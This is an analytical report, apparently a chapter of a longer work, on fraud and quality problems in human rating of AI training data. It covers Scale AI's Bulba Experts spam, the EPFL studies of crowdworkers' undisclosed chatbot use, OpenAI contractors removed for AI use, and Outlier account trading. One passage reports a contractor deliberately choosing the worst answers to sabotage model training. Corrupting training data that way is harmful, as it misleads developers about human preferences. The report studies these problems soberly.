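The best evidence that subcontracting itself added to the pressure is one rater's memory of a meeting. The rater, who worked through Digitive, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the man in charge of rating projects for Google had warned staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because "we don't have this project yet". If that is accurate, a company was promising speed to win a contract, and the raters had to work at that speed. GlobalLogic uses at least seven staffing firms, and the report suggests it may do so to make them bid against each other on labor costs, but offers no direct evidence of such bidding.

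Workers outside GlobalLogic face similar pressure. Raters of Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on data platforms, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). All of these people worked through intermediaries, so their accounts can't show whether developers that hire raters directly would allow more time. OpenAI kept in close contact with its raters during its 2020 summarization project but still set a minimum speed, so close contact doesn't necessarily remove time pressure.

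Layers of subcontracting may matter more for whether anyone corrects a bad time limit. A Digitive contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers often knew an estimated time was unrealistic, but that raters got no clarification until they were halfway through the work. A Google engineer who talked to these raters might have learned of the problem sooner. But direct hiring would not have fixed everything, because the instruction to stop skipping unfamiliar subjects reportedly came from Google.

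## Scale AI's expert programme for Google, 2023–2024

GlobalLogic's raters could add a note when they didn't know a subject. For another project, Bulba Experts, Google wanted people with subject knowledge. Scale AI ran the project, and former contractors say that many of the supposed experts lacked the required degrees and that some submitted nonsense or text from a chatbot.

Sam Blum reported this in the business magazine Inc. in June 2025, using internal Scale documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes the findings for the website Futurism. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a blog post that quotes parts of the investigation, explains that "Bulba" meant Bard, Gemini's original name.

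The workers were independent contractors on platforms such as Remotasks and Outlier. Scale owned these platforms, so although two companies formally stood between Google and each worker, a long chain of separate firms can't explain what went wrong.

### Spam and attempts to stop it

The spam came in between March 2023 and April 2024. In the internal documents, Scale staff used the word for gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Anyone can recognize gibberish, but it may take a specialist to notice incorrect information, and an honest person who didn't know the subject well enough could also have written it. The "thought processes" were presumably experts' explanations of how they had reached an answer. If ChatGPT wrote them, Google was paying for a specialist's reasoning but receiving the output of a rival company's model, even when the reasoning was correct.

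A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved this work, said there were "no background checks whatsoever". Clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified that the workers had them. The manager added that many workers were not native English speakers, which could matter for judging English prose but is a poor reason to doubt their knowledge of a subject like chemistry. A former contributor said that Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". In a passage that ArnoldIT quotes, a former contributor also said there was no authentication "at the beginning", so Scale may have added some later.

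The queue manager also remembered the Allocations team, which assigns workers to projects, sending the manager's team 800 spammers at once, who then spammed all of its tasks. This is the only count of spammers in Landymore's account, and it's one person's round number. Readers can't work out the share of bad work from it without knowing how many honest workers there were and how many tasks each person completed.

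Former contractors said Scale paid many of the spammers anyway, because there were too few people to catch them. One recalled that people "made so much money", but no total is public. Pay on Scale's platforms was usually $15 to $40 an hour, according to Inc.'s *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024).

One of the two main remedies staff tried was advising supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT. Even a perfect detector would catch only one of the three kinds of spam, since a person without a chemistry degree can write a wrong answer about chemistry without using ChatGPT.

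Scale's memos and guidelines also called for rejecting or removing workers from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports, based on internal documents, that Scale had barred users from some countries to curb cheating and had struggled for years with duplicate accounts. The journalist Jon Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, writes that Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024. Kenya and Pakistan are also named in the memos, but that doesn't prove that Remotasks cut off workers there because of spam.

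Blocking a country to stop spam also removes its honest specialists. Some spammers on Bulba Experts came back through a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else, and others could buy an account in a permitted country. People willing to lie about their location may also be more willing to fake their work, so the workers who remain from a blocked country could be less honest, on average, than the country's workers were before the block.

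### Whether the spam reached Google

Joe Osborne, a Scale spokesperson, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. He said Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Neither Landymore nor ArnoldIT quotes a reply from Google.

Osborne and the contractors could both be right, because Osborne's statement is about what Scale delivered, while the contractors mostly described what people submitted and got away with. Even if Scale paid for nonsense, it may not have delivered it, since a vendor can pay a worker, find the problem later and absorb the loss.

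The quality of the data also depends on which kinds of spam the safeguards caught. In an invented example, workers submit 1,000 answers, of which 800 are sound, 100 are gibberish and 100 are plausible but wrong. Reviewers who don't know the subject might remove 95 of the gibberish answers but only 20 of the plausible ones. The client would then receive 885 answers, including 5 that are gibberish and 80 that are plausible but wrong. The vendor could truthfully say that it removes spam, yet almost one in ten of the answers it delivered would be wrong. The client might not notice unless its own specialists read a sample.

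The published accounts don't show how much bad data reached Google, because they include neither Scale's rejection records nor an independent check of the answers it delivered. They also can't show whether any Google model got worse, which would require comparing models trained with and without the data. Landymore wonders whether the spam could explain the errors in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, but offers no evidence of a connection.

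### False credentials and poor matching

A developer can end up with the wrong person judging a chemistry answer because the worker claimed a chemistry degree they don't have, or because the vendor was short of chemists and assigned the work to someone who had truthfully reported a biology degree.

The former contractors' accounts of Bulba Experts don't make clear whether workers more often lied about having a degree or were given expert tasks without claiming one. If Scale never asked for proof, some workers may have lied because it was easy. Others may have learned that they were "experts" only when the tasks arrived. The story of the 800 spammers fits either explanation, since the Allocations team chose where to send them but may have relied on false profiles.

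Vendors have a financial reason to assign people outside their field. In a job advert, Scale AI describes its Allocation team as matching workers "with work they are qualified for" and also balancing the supply of workers with the supply of work. These aims are usually compatible, but they conflict if, for example, a client wants 200 chemists by the end of the week and the vendor has 50 chemists and several hundred idle biologists. Turning down the work costs the vendor money immediately, while the biologists' mistakes about chemistry may never be noticed.

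The sociologist Casilli, in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, goes further and accuses Scale of deliberately mismatching workers and tasks to justify low pay. He doesn't give evidence of that motive, and a shortage of the right people could produce the same mismatches. He also cites an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored, which found thousands of highly qualified recruits left idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. If this is right, a shortage of qualified people wasn't always the problem. But a vendor might recruit far more specialists than it needs so that it can start new projects quickly, and many would then be idle even if it matched everyone correctly.

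Scale's own publicity is consistent with many of its experts being idle. Outlier advertises more than 900,000 verified experts and more than $600 million in payments. Taken at face value, these figures average about $670 per expert, or between 17 and 44 hours of work at $15 to $40 an hour. The average is rough because both figures are minimums, and it could hide a small group of people who work full-time. Still, it suggests that the number of experts signed up is a poor guide to who does the work.

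Scale AI also reports that 84% of its contributors have advanced degrees or professional credentials in fields like medicine, engineering and the sciences. This figure has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many of them work on tasks in their own field.

False credentials and poorly matched expertise need different checks. A vendor can catch false credentials by confirming the degree with the university and checking that the person doing the work is the one who earned it. Neither step would catch a biologist assigned to chemistry tasks, because the biologist's degree is real. Someone has to compare each task's subject with the worker's field, and the vendor has little reason to do this carefully. The client could do it if it received workers' verified fields along with their answers. It could also hide a few questions among the tasks that a chemist should get right, which might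 expose both impostors and misassigned biologists unless they used a chatbot to answer.

### Who could have warned Google

The strongest evidence that subcontracting contributed to the problem is the queue manager's claim that Scale didn't enforce its clients' degree requirements. A developer hiring workers itself in a hurry could also fail to check their degrees, but it would know that it hadn't, whereas Google could have believed that Scale had checked them.

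ArnoldIT puts much of the blame on Google's management, which the blogger believes chose to rely on Scale and then had little involvement in the operation. That is plausible, but the post doesn't establish whether or how Google monitored the work. Google may have tested samples and returned bad batches.

Workers who noticed a problem would often have struggled to report it to the client, because they rarely knew who the client was. According to Inc., Scale said it had set up Remotasks as a separate platform "to protect customer confidentiality". Confidentiality is a legitimate reason, since a developer may not want rivals to learn what it is training, but it also leaves workers with nobody to contact except the vendor.

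In a related project called Bulba Ice, Remotasks offered small businesses up to $700 for each spreadsheet of their data. The name suggests that the project was also for Google, but Inc. doesn't identify the client. More than a thousand people took part, and in March 2024 their chat channel had one manager to answer questions. When the project stopped abruptly that month, the manager had instructions not to reply and watched the messages come in for about two weeks.

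Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, received $2,100 for three spreadsheets and then sent 37 more. Remotasks rejected all 37 for repeating questions, though she says a manager had told her this was allowed. Another participant, who filed a whistleblower complaint, could see no difference between the datasets that Remotasks accepted and those it rejected. Scale said that the project had attracted more submissions than expected, and that it had told each person their status and paid in full for eligible data. Several participants disputed this.

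Bulba Ice can't show how Scale reviewed work on Bulba Experts, because spreadsheets from a hair salon are very different from an expert's reasoning. But both accounts point to the same shortage of people to supervise the work, which could have let spammers through on one project and left honest contributors without answers on the other.

Scale's handling of documents also gave cheats an opportunity. Business Insider found at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google projects in public Google Docs, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Anyone with the link could read them, and outsiders could edit some of Scale's files. A spammer could have used a manual to learn what reviewers looked for, and a careless or malicious edit could have misled every worker who read the file. There is no evidence that either happened.

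### Why Google and OpenAI left Scale

The timing suggests that Scale lost its biggest clients because of its deal with Meta, so their departure is not proof that its data was bad. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters then reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to cut ties with Scale. Google competes with Meta, and Fortune reported concerns that the deal could let Meta learn about its rivals' projects through Scale.

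Google had also kept working with Scale for more than a year after the spam described in the Bulba documents. This could mean that little of the spam reached Google. Google might equally have failed to notice it, or had no other supplier that could provide as many workers.

Quality may have played a larger part in OpenAI's decision. A spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune, that OpenAI was already winding down its work with Scale before Meta's investment because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. But just after the deal, OpenAI's chief financial officer had signaled that the company meant to keep working with Scale. Even if the spokesperson's account is complete, it describes a shortage of specialized people, not spam. Scale also supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

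Meta's reaction would be stronger evidence, because Meta had a large financial interest in Scale's success. According to Casilli, TechCrunch reported that Meta had found Scale's data below the promised standard and had turned to Scale's competitors Mercor and Surge. He calls Meta a victim of fraud, but disappointing data doesn't establish that anyone deceived it. The report also concerns work for a different client, more than a year after the problems on Bulba Experts.

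## Measuring undisclosed chatbot use on Mechanical Turk

The accounts of Bulba Experts don't show how often workers submitted text from a chatbot. Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, first tried to measure this in two studies in mid-2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They studied crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and estimated that chatbots had helped write about a third of the answers. But the task was unusually easy to give to a chatbot, and both studies are more than three years old.

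### The first estimate

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is a marketplace where anyone can post small tasks and pay people to do them. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers there $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The instructions didn't mention chatbots. Forty-four workers wrote 48 summaries, and removing duplicates left 46.

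GPTZero, a general detector of AI text, identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this one task. For human writing, they used the 16 medical abstracts and 128 summaries from a 2019 experiment, before ChatGPT existed, and they added 320 summaries generated by ChatGPT. The classifier correctly labeled 99% of the summaries left out of its training.

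For each new summary, the classifier gives a probability that a chatbot wrote it. The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as chatbot-written with a cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off and leaves out the uncertainty from the small sample. The 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher one.

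The paper's abstract applies the range to workers, but its results apply it to summaries. This makes little difference, because almost everyone wrote only one summary, and averaging over workers gave the same figures. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) says these workers used chatbots "to cheat", which is less accurate because nobody had told them not to use chatbots.

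The researchers also recorded each worker's keystrokes, copying and pasting. They used these records only to check the classifier's estimate afterwards, although the paper's abstract suggests that the records helped produce it. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted phrases from the medical abstract and rearranged them. But in 13 of the summaries that involved pasting, the longest passage shared with the medical abstract was less than a tenth of that abstract's length. The classifier labeled ten of these 13 as a chatbot's work.

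Both results are consistent with a good classifier, but five typed summaries are a weak test. A classifier that wrongly flagged 20% of human summaries would still classify all five correctly about a third of the time.

### A larger study on Prolific

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task in July 2023 with 168 workers, this time on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. They again gave no instructions about chatbots, and the classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries.

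The researchers then corrected this figure for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier flags a share $q$ of all summaries, wrongly flags a share $a$ of the human ones and misses a share $b$ of the chatbot's, the true share is

$$\frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Using error rates from their training data, the researchers estimated 35.4%. However, the human summaries in that data were several years old, so the classifier may have made more mistakes on human writing from 2023. The copying records allow a rough check. Among workers who copied nothing, the classifier flagged 9%. If all of these were mistakes, $a$ is 0.09. With $b$ at 0.035, roughly the highest miss rate in the researchers' own tests, the estimate falls to about 28%, which is still a lot of chatbot use.

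### Asking workers not to use chatbots

Later that month, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups. They asked some workers to use their own words, told others not to use ChatGPT because the researchers would be monitoring them, and gave the rest neither instruction. They also made chatbots harder to use for some workers by showing the medical abstract as an image or disabling copying and pasting. The table gives the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in each group.

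| Request | Normal text | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Don't use ChatGPT | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut estimated chatbot use by more than 40%. Asking people to use their own words made no clear difference by itself. Each group had only about 80 workers, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

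Afterwards, the researchers asked the workers whether they had used AI and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay or accounts. They also checked for blank lines that ChatGPT's website could add to copied text, and for workers who finished faster than a person could plausibly read and type. Both signs are hard to explain innocently. Of the 31 workers who showed either sign, only 11 admitted using a chatbot. Surveys that rely on workers' own reports therefore probably underestimate chatbot use.

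### Better summaries that were more alike

The summaries that the classifier attributed to chatbots scored higher on the study's main measure of quality. They kept 40.1% of the keywords for essential information, such as who took part in a trial and what happened to them, compared with 31.2% for human summaries. A buyer who checks only for quality could end up rewarding chatbot use.

Chatbot summaries of the same abstract were also much more alike than human ones. Measured by the longest sequence of words that two summaries shared in the same order, the average similarity was 45.6% for chatbot summaries and 27.1% for human ones. Raters who used the same chatbot to give feedback would tend to share its mistakes as well.

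Even among summaries that the classifier labeled as human, telling workers not to use ChatGPT lowered keyword retention by 6.2%. People who would have used a chatbot may have written poor summaries instead. Or the classifier may have missed some chatbot summaries in the other groups, which would have made those groups' "human" writing look better than it was.

### Why preference ratings are different

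A worker who pastes a medical abstract into a chatbot can get a usable summary in seconds instead of spending several minutes reading and writing. A rater choosing between answers A and B can also ask a chatbot, but clicking on one at random is even quicker. The EPFL estimates can't show how many lazy raters would do each. They are probably a better guide to work that involves writing, such as example answers, rubrics and critiques, than to choosing between answers.

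*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) describes a 2025 survey experiment that asked crowdworkers about privacy and drones, and included a multiple-choice question to check that they had understood a paragraph. Of the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot for the written answers, 67.4% got this question right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing but answered the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. On a rating project, people who did this could choose between two responses at random and still submit a polished explanation.

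Raters who do consult a chatbot would cause a different problem, because their errors would be systematic. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) openly showed crowdworkers a model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but people often adopted them, which moved their labels towards the model's. Raters who secretly ask a chatbot to save effort would probably rely on it at least as much.

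Chatbot use is also harder to measure in ratings, because a click leaves no text to classify. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is usually no correct answer to compare a rating with either.

Zhang and colleagues propose a statistical test that needs neither text nor correct answers. The buyer asks a chatbot the same questions the raters answered, then keeps only those for which the chatbot chose A. On these questions, honest raters should agree with each other more often about the same question than about two different questions, because their answers depend on what the question asks. Raters who copied the chatbot would have chosen A every time, so they would agree equally often in both cases. The test can identify people who copy or guess, but it is less reliable against someone who combines their own opinion with the chatbot's. The researchers tested it on simulated cheating,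 so the study doesn't estimate how many real raters cheat.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once for every written question. These criteria flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (84%). They could not confirm who had used a chatbot, and someone who drafted answers in a word processor could also have been flagged for pasting.

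Another project found a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed keystrokes from 928 people between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. These people were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some may have had another person do the work.

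The two studies used different tasks and methods, so their results don't establish that chatbot use on Prolific fell from a third in 2023 to less than a tenth in 2025. Workers summarized a medical paper in the first study and answered a survey in the second. Among workers who faced no restrictions in the 2023 experiment, blank lines and implausible speeds flagged only 10.9%, while the classifier's estimate was 27.6%. Pasting and typing records may similarly miss many chatbot users, such as people who retype an answer.

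Some higher figures for Prolific measure something else:

- Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe chatbot-influenced answers in "up to 45% of submissions". Their account of the pilot study shows that 45% is the share of people who copied or pasted anything on a page with a written question.
- Nearly a third of Prolific users in a survey of about 800 said that they had used chatbots in some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This doesn't mean that they used one for a third of their answers.

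About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that people were coordinating or that one person was running several accounts. The 84% for MTurk may therefore not represent 41 independent decisions to use a chatbot.

Researchers have also tried to count surveys completed entirely by software. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* detected automated completion in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% of responses on every other platform it tested. The detected responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned survey bots than of modern AI. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. A political scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) objects that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector.

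*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Inattentive humans may also have failed the tests, which could explain part of the gap.

### Platforms and vendors

MTurk and Prolific each put only one company between the person who posts a task and the person who does it, so secret chatbot use doesn't require a long chain of subcontractors. The number of companies also can't explain why Xu and Malkin found ten times as much suspected chatbot use on MTurk as on Prolific. On both platforms, they offered the same pay and required participants to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%. How a platform selects and checks its workers may therefore matter more than how many companies are involved. Prolific,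 for example, advertises that it checks participants' identities. But the two platforms may attract different people, and neither comparison includes workers the researchers hired directly.

All of these estimates come from research platforms, and the rate of chatbot use among vendors' raters could be higher or lower than on either platform. A Project Lily rater who earns over $50 an hour has more to lose than someone who earns $1 for a summary, and some vendors monitor their workers with time-tracking software. But someone who rates chatbot answers every day has more reason to find a shortcut than someone filling in a five-minute survey.

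## OpenAI contractors removed for using AI, 2026

The EPFL team studied crowdworkers who earned about a dollar per summary. In 2026, two news investigations reported that some people who train commercial AI models through vendors secretly use chatbots. The workers quoted say the practice is common, and at least one employer removed someone for it, but neither investigation measured how many raters do it.

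### The 404 Media investigation

On 22 September 2026, eight days after his report on Project Lily, Cox reported in 404 Media that contractors had lost their jobs training OpenAI's models because they used AI to do the work. He had internal documents and interviews with three people who worked on OpenAI projects, two of them through Mercor. He kept all three anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press.

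One of the three said that people used AI "all the time" and that it was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Two said that people had been fired or "offboarded" for using AI. The best evidence of a removal comes from a contractor who admitted using AI and gave Cox what they described as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. That word could also cover other kinds of fraud, but it fits the contractor's admission.

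None of this shows what share of contractors used AI. One of the documents gives a figure of more than ten thousand contractors, but that is the size of some projects, not the number of people who used AI. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but "tons" could mean thirty people or five hundred.

Even an exact count of removals would be a poor guide to how many raters use chatbots, because the count also depends on what share of those users reviewers catch. If a project removes 100 of its 10,000 raters, it could be that 1% used a chatbot and reviewers caught them all, or that 20% did and reviewers caught one in twenty. Some of the 100 might also be innocent.

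Many contractors also post examples of someone's work on Slack, a workplace messaging app, and ask each other "Is this AI?" One contractor told Cox that the answer was usually yes. But people presumably post examples that already look suspicious, and the replies are only colleagues' opinions.

### Instructions for reviewers

Contractors who review other contractors' work have instructions to look for signs of AI use. According to Cox, these can include repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many em dashes) and very fast work. Reviewers should judge the overall pattern instead of relying on a single clue, according to one internal document.

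The same document forbids reviewers to use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable, and names GPTZero. It also forbids them to use AI, including the writing assistant Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write feedback. Scale, by contrast, had recommended a detector on Bulba Experts.

The ban on detectors is sensible if the tools are as poor as GPTZero was in the EPFL team's test in 2023. Newer detectors may be better, but even a low rate of false alarms causes trouble when people submit a lot of work. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that it flags an honest rater at least once in 200 written tasks is

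$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

so a vendor that removed everyone with a single flag would eventually remove most of its honest raters. Looking for a pattern over many tasks avoids this particular problem. It doesn't make the reviewers reliable, however, since an honest rater may habitually use em dashes, repeat favorite phrases and work quickly after months of practice. It isn't clear how often reviewers accuse the wrong person.

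Another instruction in the document makes such mistakes harder to correct: "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that people who know what reviewers look for can hide it more easily. This is a reasonable precaution against cheats, but an honest rater who doesn't know why they were accused can't offer an explanation, such as having used the same stock phrases for years.

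Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using large language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes people from a project when it confirms they have used AI. The investment in detection tools seems to conflict with telling reviewers that detectors are unreliable, but Mercor may mean other tools, such as its time-tracking software. Mercor didn't explain in its statement what counts as confirmation.

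Banning raters from using AI may also protect ChatGPT users' privacy. Project Lily's raters read real conversations, sometimes with a summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI first filters out personal information, but Cox notes that the filter can miss some. A rater who pasted one of these conversations into another company's chatbot would pass on a stranger's private information, though Cox doesn't report a case of this.

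### Three workers' accounts in New Scientist

In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews with three AI trainers under the names Alice, Bob and Carol. HuffPost Greece reports on them at length, and a forum thread started by the user Infrapink quotes parts of the English text.

Alice said she felt guilty "not in the slightest" about using ChatGPT for training tasks. Every company she had worked for had clear rules about it and was visibly trying to catch people. She took this as a sign that the companies cared, but she didn't think they could stop it and believed that only the most careless users get caught.

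Bob used AI against the rules while working for Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Outlier then promoted him to a role where he had to catch others doing the same. It tracked workers with Hubstaff, a program that took screenshots of their desktops at random intervals, and Bob checked these for signs of chatbot use. Some showed ChatGPT open in another tab, and sometimes he could tell from the names of folders on a worker's desktop.

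Such screenshots differ from the clues Cox describes because they show what was on a worker's computer, not just what the finished work looked like. They still need interpretation, because a worker with a chatbot open might have used it to write the whole answer or for something unrelated to the task.

Bob also said that management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning". This inconsistency may matter more to clients than the monitoring itself. A client can ban AI in its contract with a vendor, but it can't easily tell whether the vendor's managers enforce the ban or ignore it when a deadline approaches. Bob's account doesn't establish that Outlier's managers broke a promise to any client, or that they knew about his AI use when they promoted him.

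Carol first used AI to check her work against the project guidelines. She said she had been terrified of losing her income, and that it then became easier to put everything through a language model. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help create the scenario and another to help make the accompanying files. She feels somewhat guilty about this.

Her first use of AI may have improved the data, if the chatbot identified a rule she had overlooked. The scenarios are more worrying. Tasha Kozak, the school social worker who writes tasks for Mercor, can draw on years of reading real pupils' records. If she had a chatbot invent the records instead, they might look professional but leave out the oddities that make real cases difficult, and a developer would then be testing its model on a chatbot's idea of social work.

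New Scientist was writing about trainers who use AI, so the fact that all three interviewees admitted to it doesn't show that most trainers do. Alice called the practice widespread, but people who break a rule often assume that everyone else does too. Bob was in a better position to know because he saw other workers' screens, but HuffPost Greece gives no count from him. His account also concerns Outlier, while the contractors who spoke to Cox were working on OpenAI projects.

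Both investigations also discuss the danger of "model collapse", in which models trained on AI-generated text get progressively worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that full collapse was a worst case and probably wasn't happening, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that Cox's report doesn't prove collapse in OpenAI's systems. But raters can do harm without causing collapse, for instance by passing off a chatbot's preferences as human.

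### Pay and other reasons

Alice blamed the companies, saying they should offer quality contracts if they want quality data. Instead, she said, they pay struggling people starvation wages and drop them when projects end without warning. Carol feared losing her income. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox, "I just needed a little boost", and said there was "no joy in the work".

Low pay can't be the whole explanation if people also use chatbots on well-paid projects, and some of OpenAI's projects pay well. The Project Lily rater earned over $50 an hour, and Moneywise found Mercor advertising a role for a writing expert at $75 to $150 an hour. Alice's complaint about starvation wages doesn't apply to these jobs.

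This argument is incomplete, though, because nothing suggests that the Project Lily rater used AI, and the pay of the contractor with the termination letter isn't public. Many raters on platforms such as Scale's also earn much less. Chatbot use could still be concentrated among the worst-paid raters, and settling the question would require comparing removal rates across projects that pay different amounts for similar work.

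The method of payment may matter as much as the amount. A rater paid per task can earn more by using a chatbot to finish more tasks. A rater paid by the hour doesn't have that motive, so they must use one for some other reason, such as to avoid boredom or mistakes. Carol and the contractor with the letter gave similar reasons, although it isn't clear how either was paid.

Raters with high hourly pay can also have precarious incomes. In October 2026, La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* described a study of 35 European Outlier workers by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works. The workers earned an average of 1,214 euros a month on the platform, but some made over 4,000 and others barely 100. Many relied on Outlier for 70% to 100% of their income. The sample is small, and DiPLab's co-director is Casilli, the sociologist critical of Scale. Still, the spread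 in earnings suggests that an hourly rate alone is a poor measure of how secure a rater feels.

Workers who can't afford to lose a job may still cheat, even though cheating is the thing most likely to get them fired, because they can also lose the job by being slow or making mistakes. A first-person account in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes tasks with a limit of up to three hours. Anyone who ran out of time could lose hours of work without pay, while rushing brought bad scores from reviewers. The company threatened to remove people from projects if their quality or speed fell too low. The writer doesn't mention using AI, but a chatbot could help with both speed and quality, and a frightened worker might decide that using one was less risky than falling short.

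Job insecurity can also make the threat of removal less effective. At 20 hours a week, a rater on $50 an hour whose project ends next week stands to lose only $1,000 in pay, while a rater on $20 an hour whose project will last another six months stands to lose over $10,000. Longer contracts may therefore make raters fear removal more than higher wages would. These figures exclude any future work the rater might lose, which could be worth much more. Mercor's statement mentions removal from the project but not whether the person can join another one.

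Clients can cause some of this insecurity themselves. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, whom a broker had hired to work for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers got no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, so she had to compete with more people for tasks. Victoria doesn't say she used AI, and she may have known only from the broker that the client cut the time. But if the lab did cut it, it could have done the same to raters it employed directly.

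### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random without paying attention to them, and at other times deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. They weren't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers, but said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse", according to International Business Times Australia.

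Low pay and time pressure don't explain the deliberate choices. Picking the worst answer takes more effort than clicking at random, because the rater has to read and compare the answers. The contractor had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at all, which suggests an objection to AI itself. A rater with that objection might do the same with good pay and a permanent job at OpenAI.

The rules against AI wouldn't stop this sabotage either, because a person can do it without AI, leaving no repetitive phrases or suspicious punctuation. Still, this is one anonymous person's account of their own behavior, and Cox doesn't name the companies whose models were involved. The account doesn't prove that such sabotage is common or that it harmed a model. Any harm would depend on how many raters did it and how the developer combined their ratings.

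### Ratings submitted before a removal

Removing a rater does not remove the ratings they have already submitted. A rater who completes 15 tasks a day, five days a week, will have submitted 300 after four weeks. If batches go to the developer weekly and reviewers catch the rater at the end of the fourth week, the developer may already have the first 225.

Mercor's statement covers what happens to the contractor but not what happens to their earlier work. Mercor might recheck all of it and tell OpenAI which ratings to discard, or it might only give the remaining tasks to someone else. OpenAI made no detailed public reply in Cox's report, according to International Business Times Australia, so it isn't clear which happens.

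The contracting chain could make the most difference when OpenAI needs to trace a dismissed rater's past work. If OpenAI employed the raters itself, it could look up everything that person had submitted. But it gets them through Mercor, and on Project Lily also through the recruiter Crossing Hurdles, so it may depend on another company to report the problem and identify the affected ratings. To report it, that company would have to admit that it had sold a chatbot's work as human.

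## The trade in Outlier accounts

OpenAI or its vendor can trace a dismissed rater's past work only if the person named on the account did it. On Outlier, Scale AI's platform, someone else may have done it. On Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram, people offer to sell accounts for AI training work, or look for someone in a poorer country to do the tasks for a cut of the earnings. Both lead to account sharing, in which the person doing the work is not the one whose identity the vendor verified.

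The most detailed investigation is AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, who entered this market under false names. The article is undated, but they probably did most of the work between spring 2024 and mid-2025. The article mentions events of March 2024, came from a fellowship that ended in 2025, and gives Scale's valuation as $13.8 billion, less than half of what Meta's investment implied in June 2025.

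### Why a foreign account is worth buying

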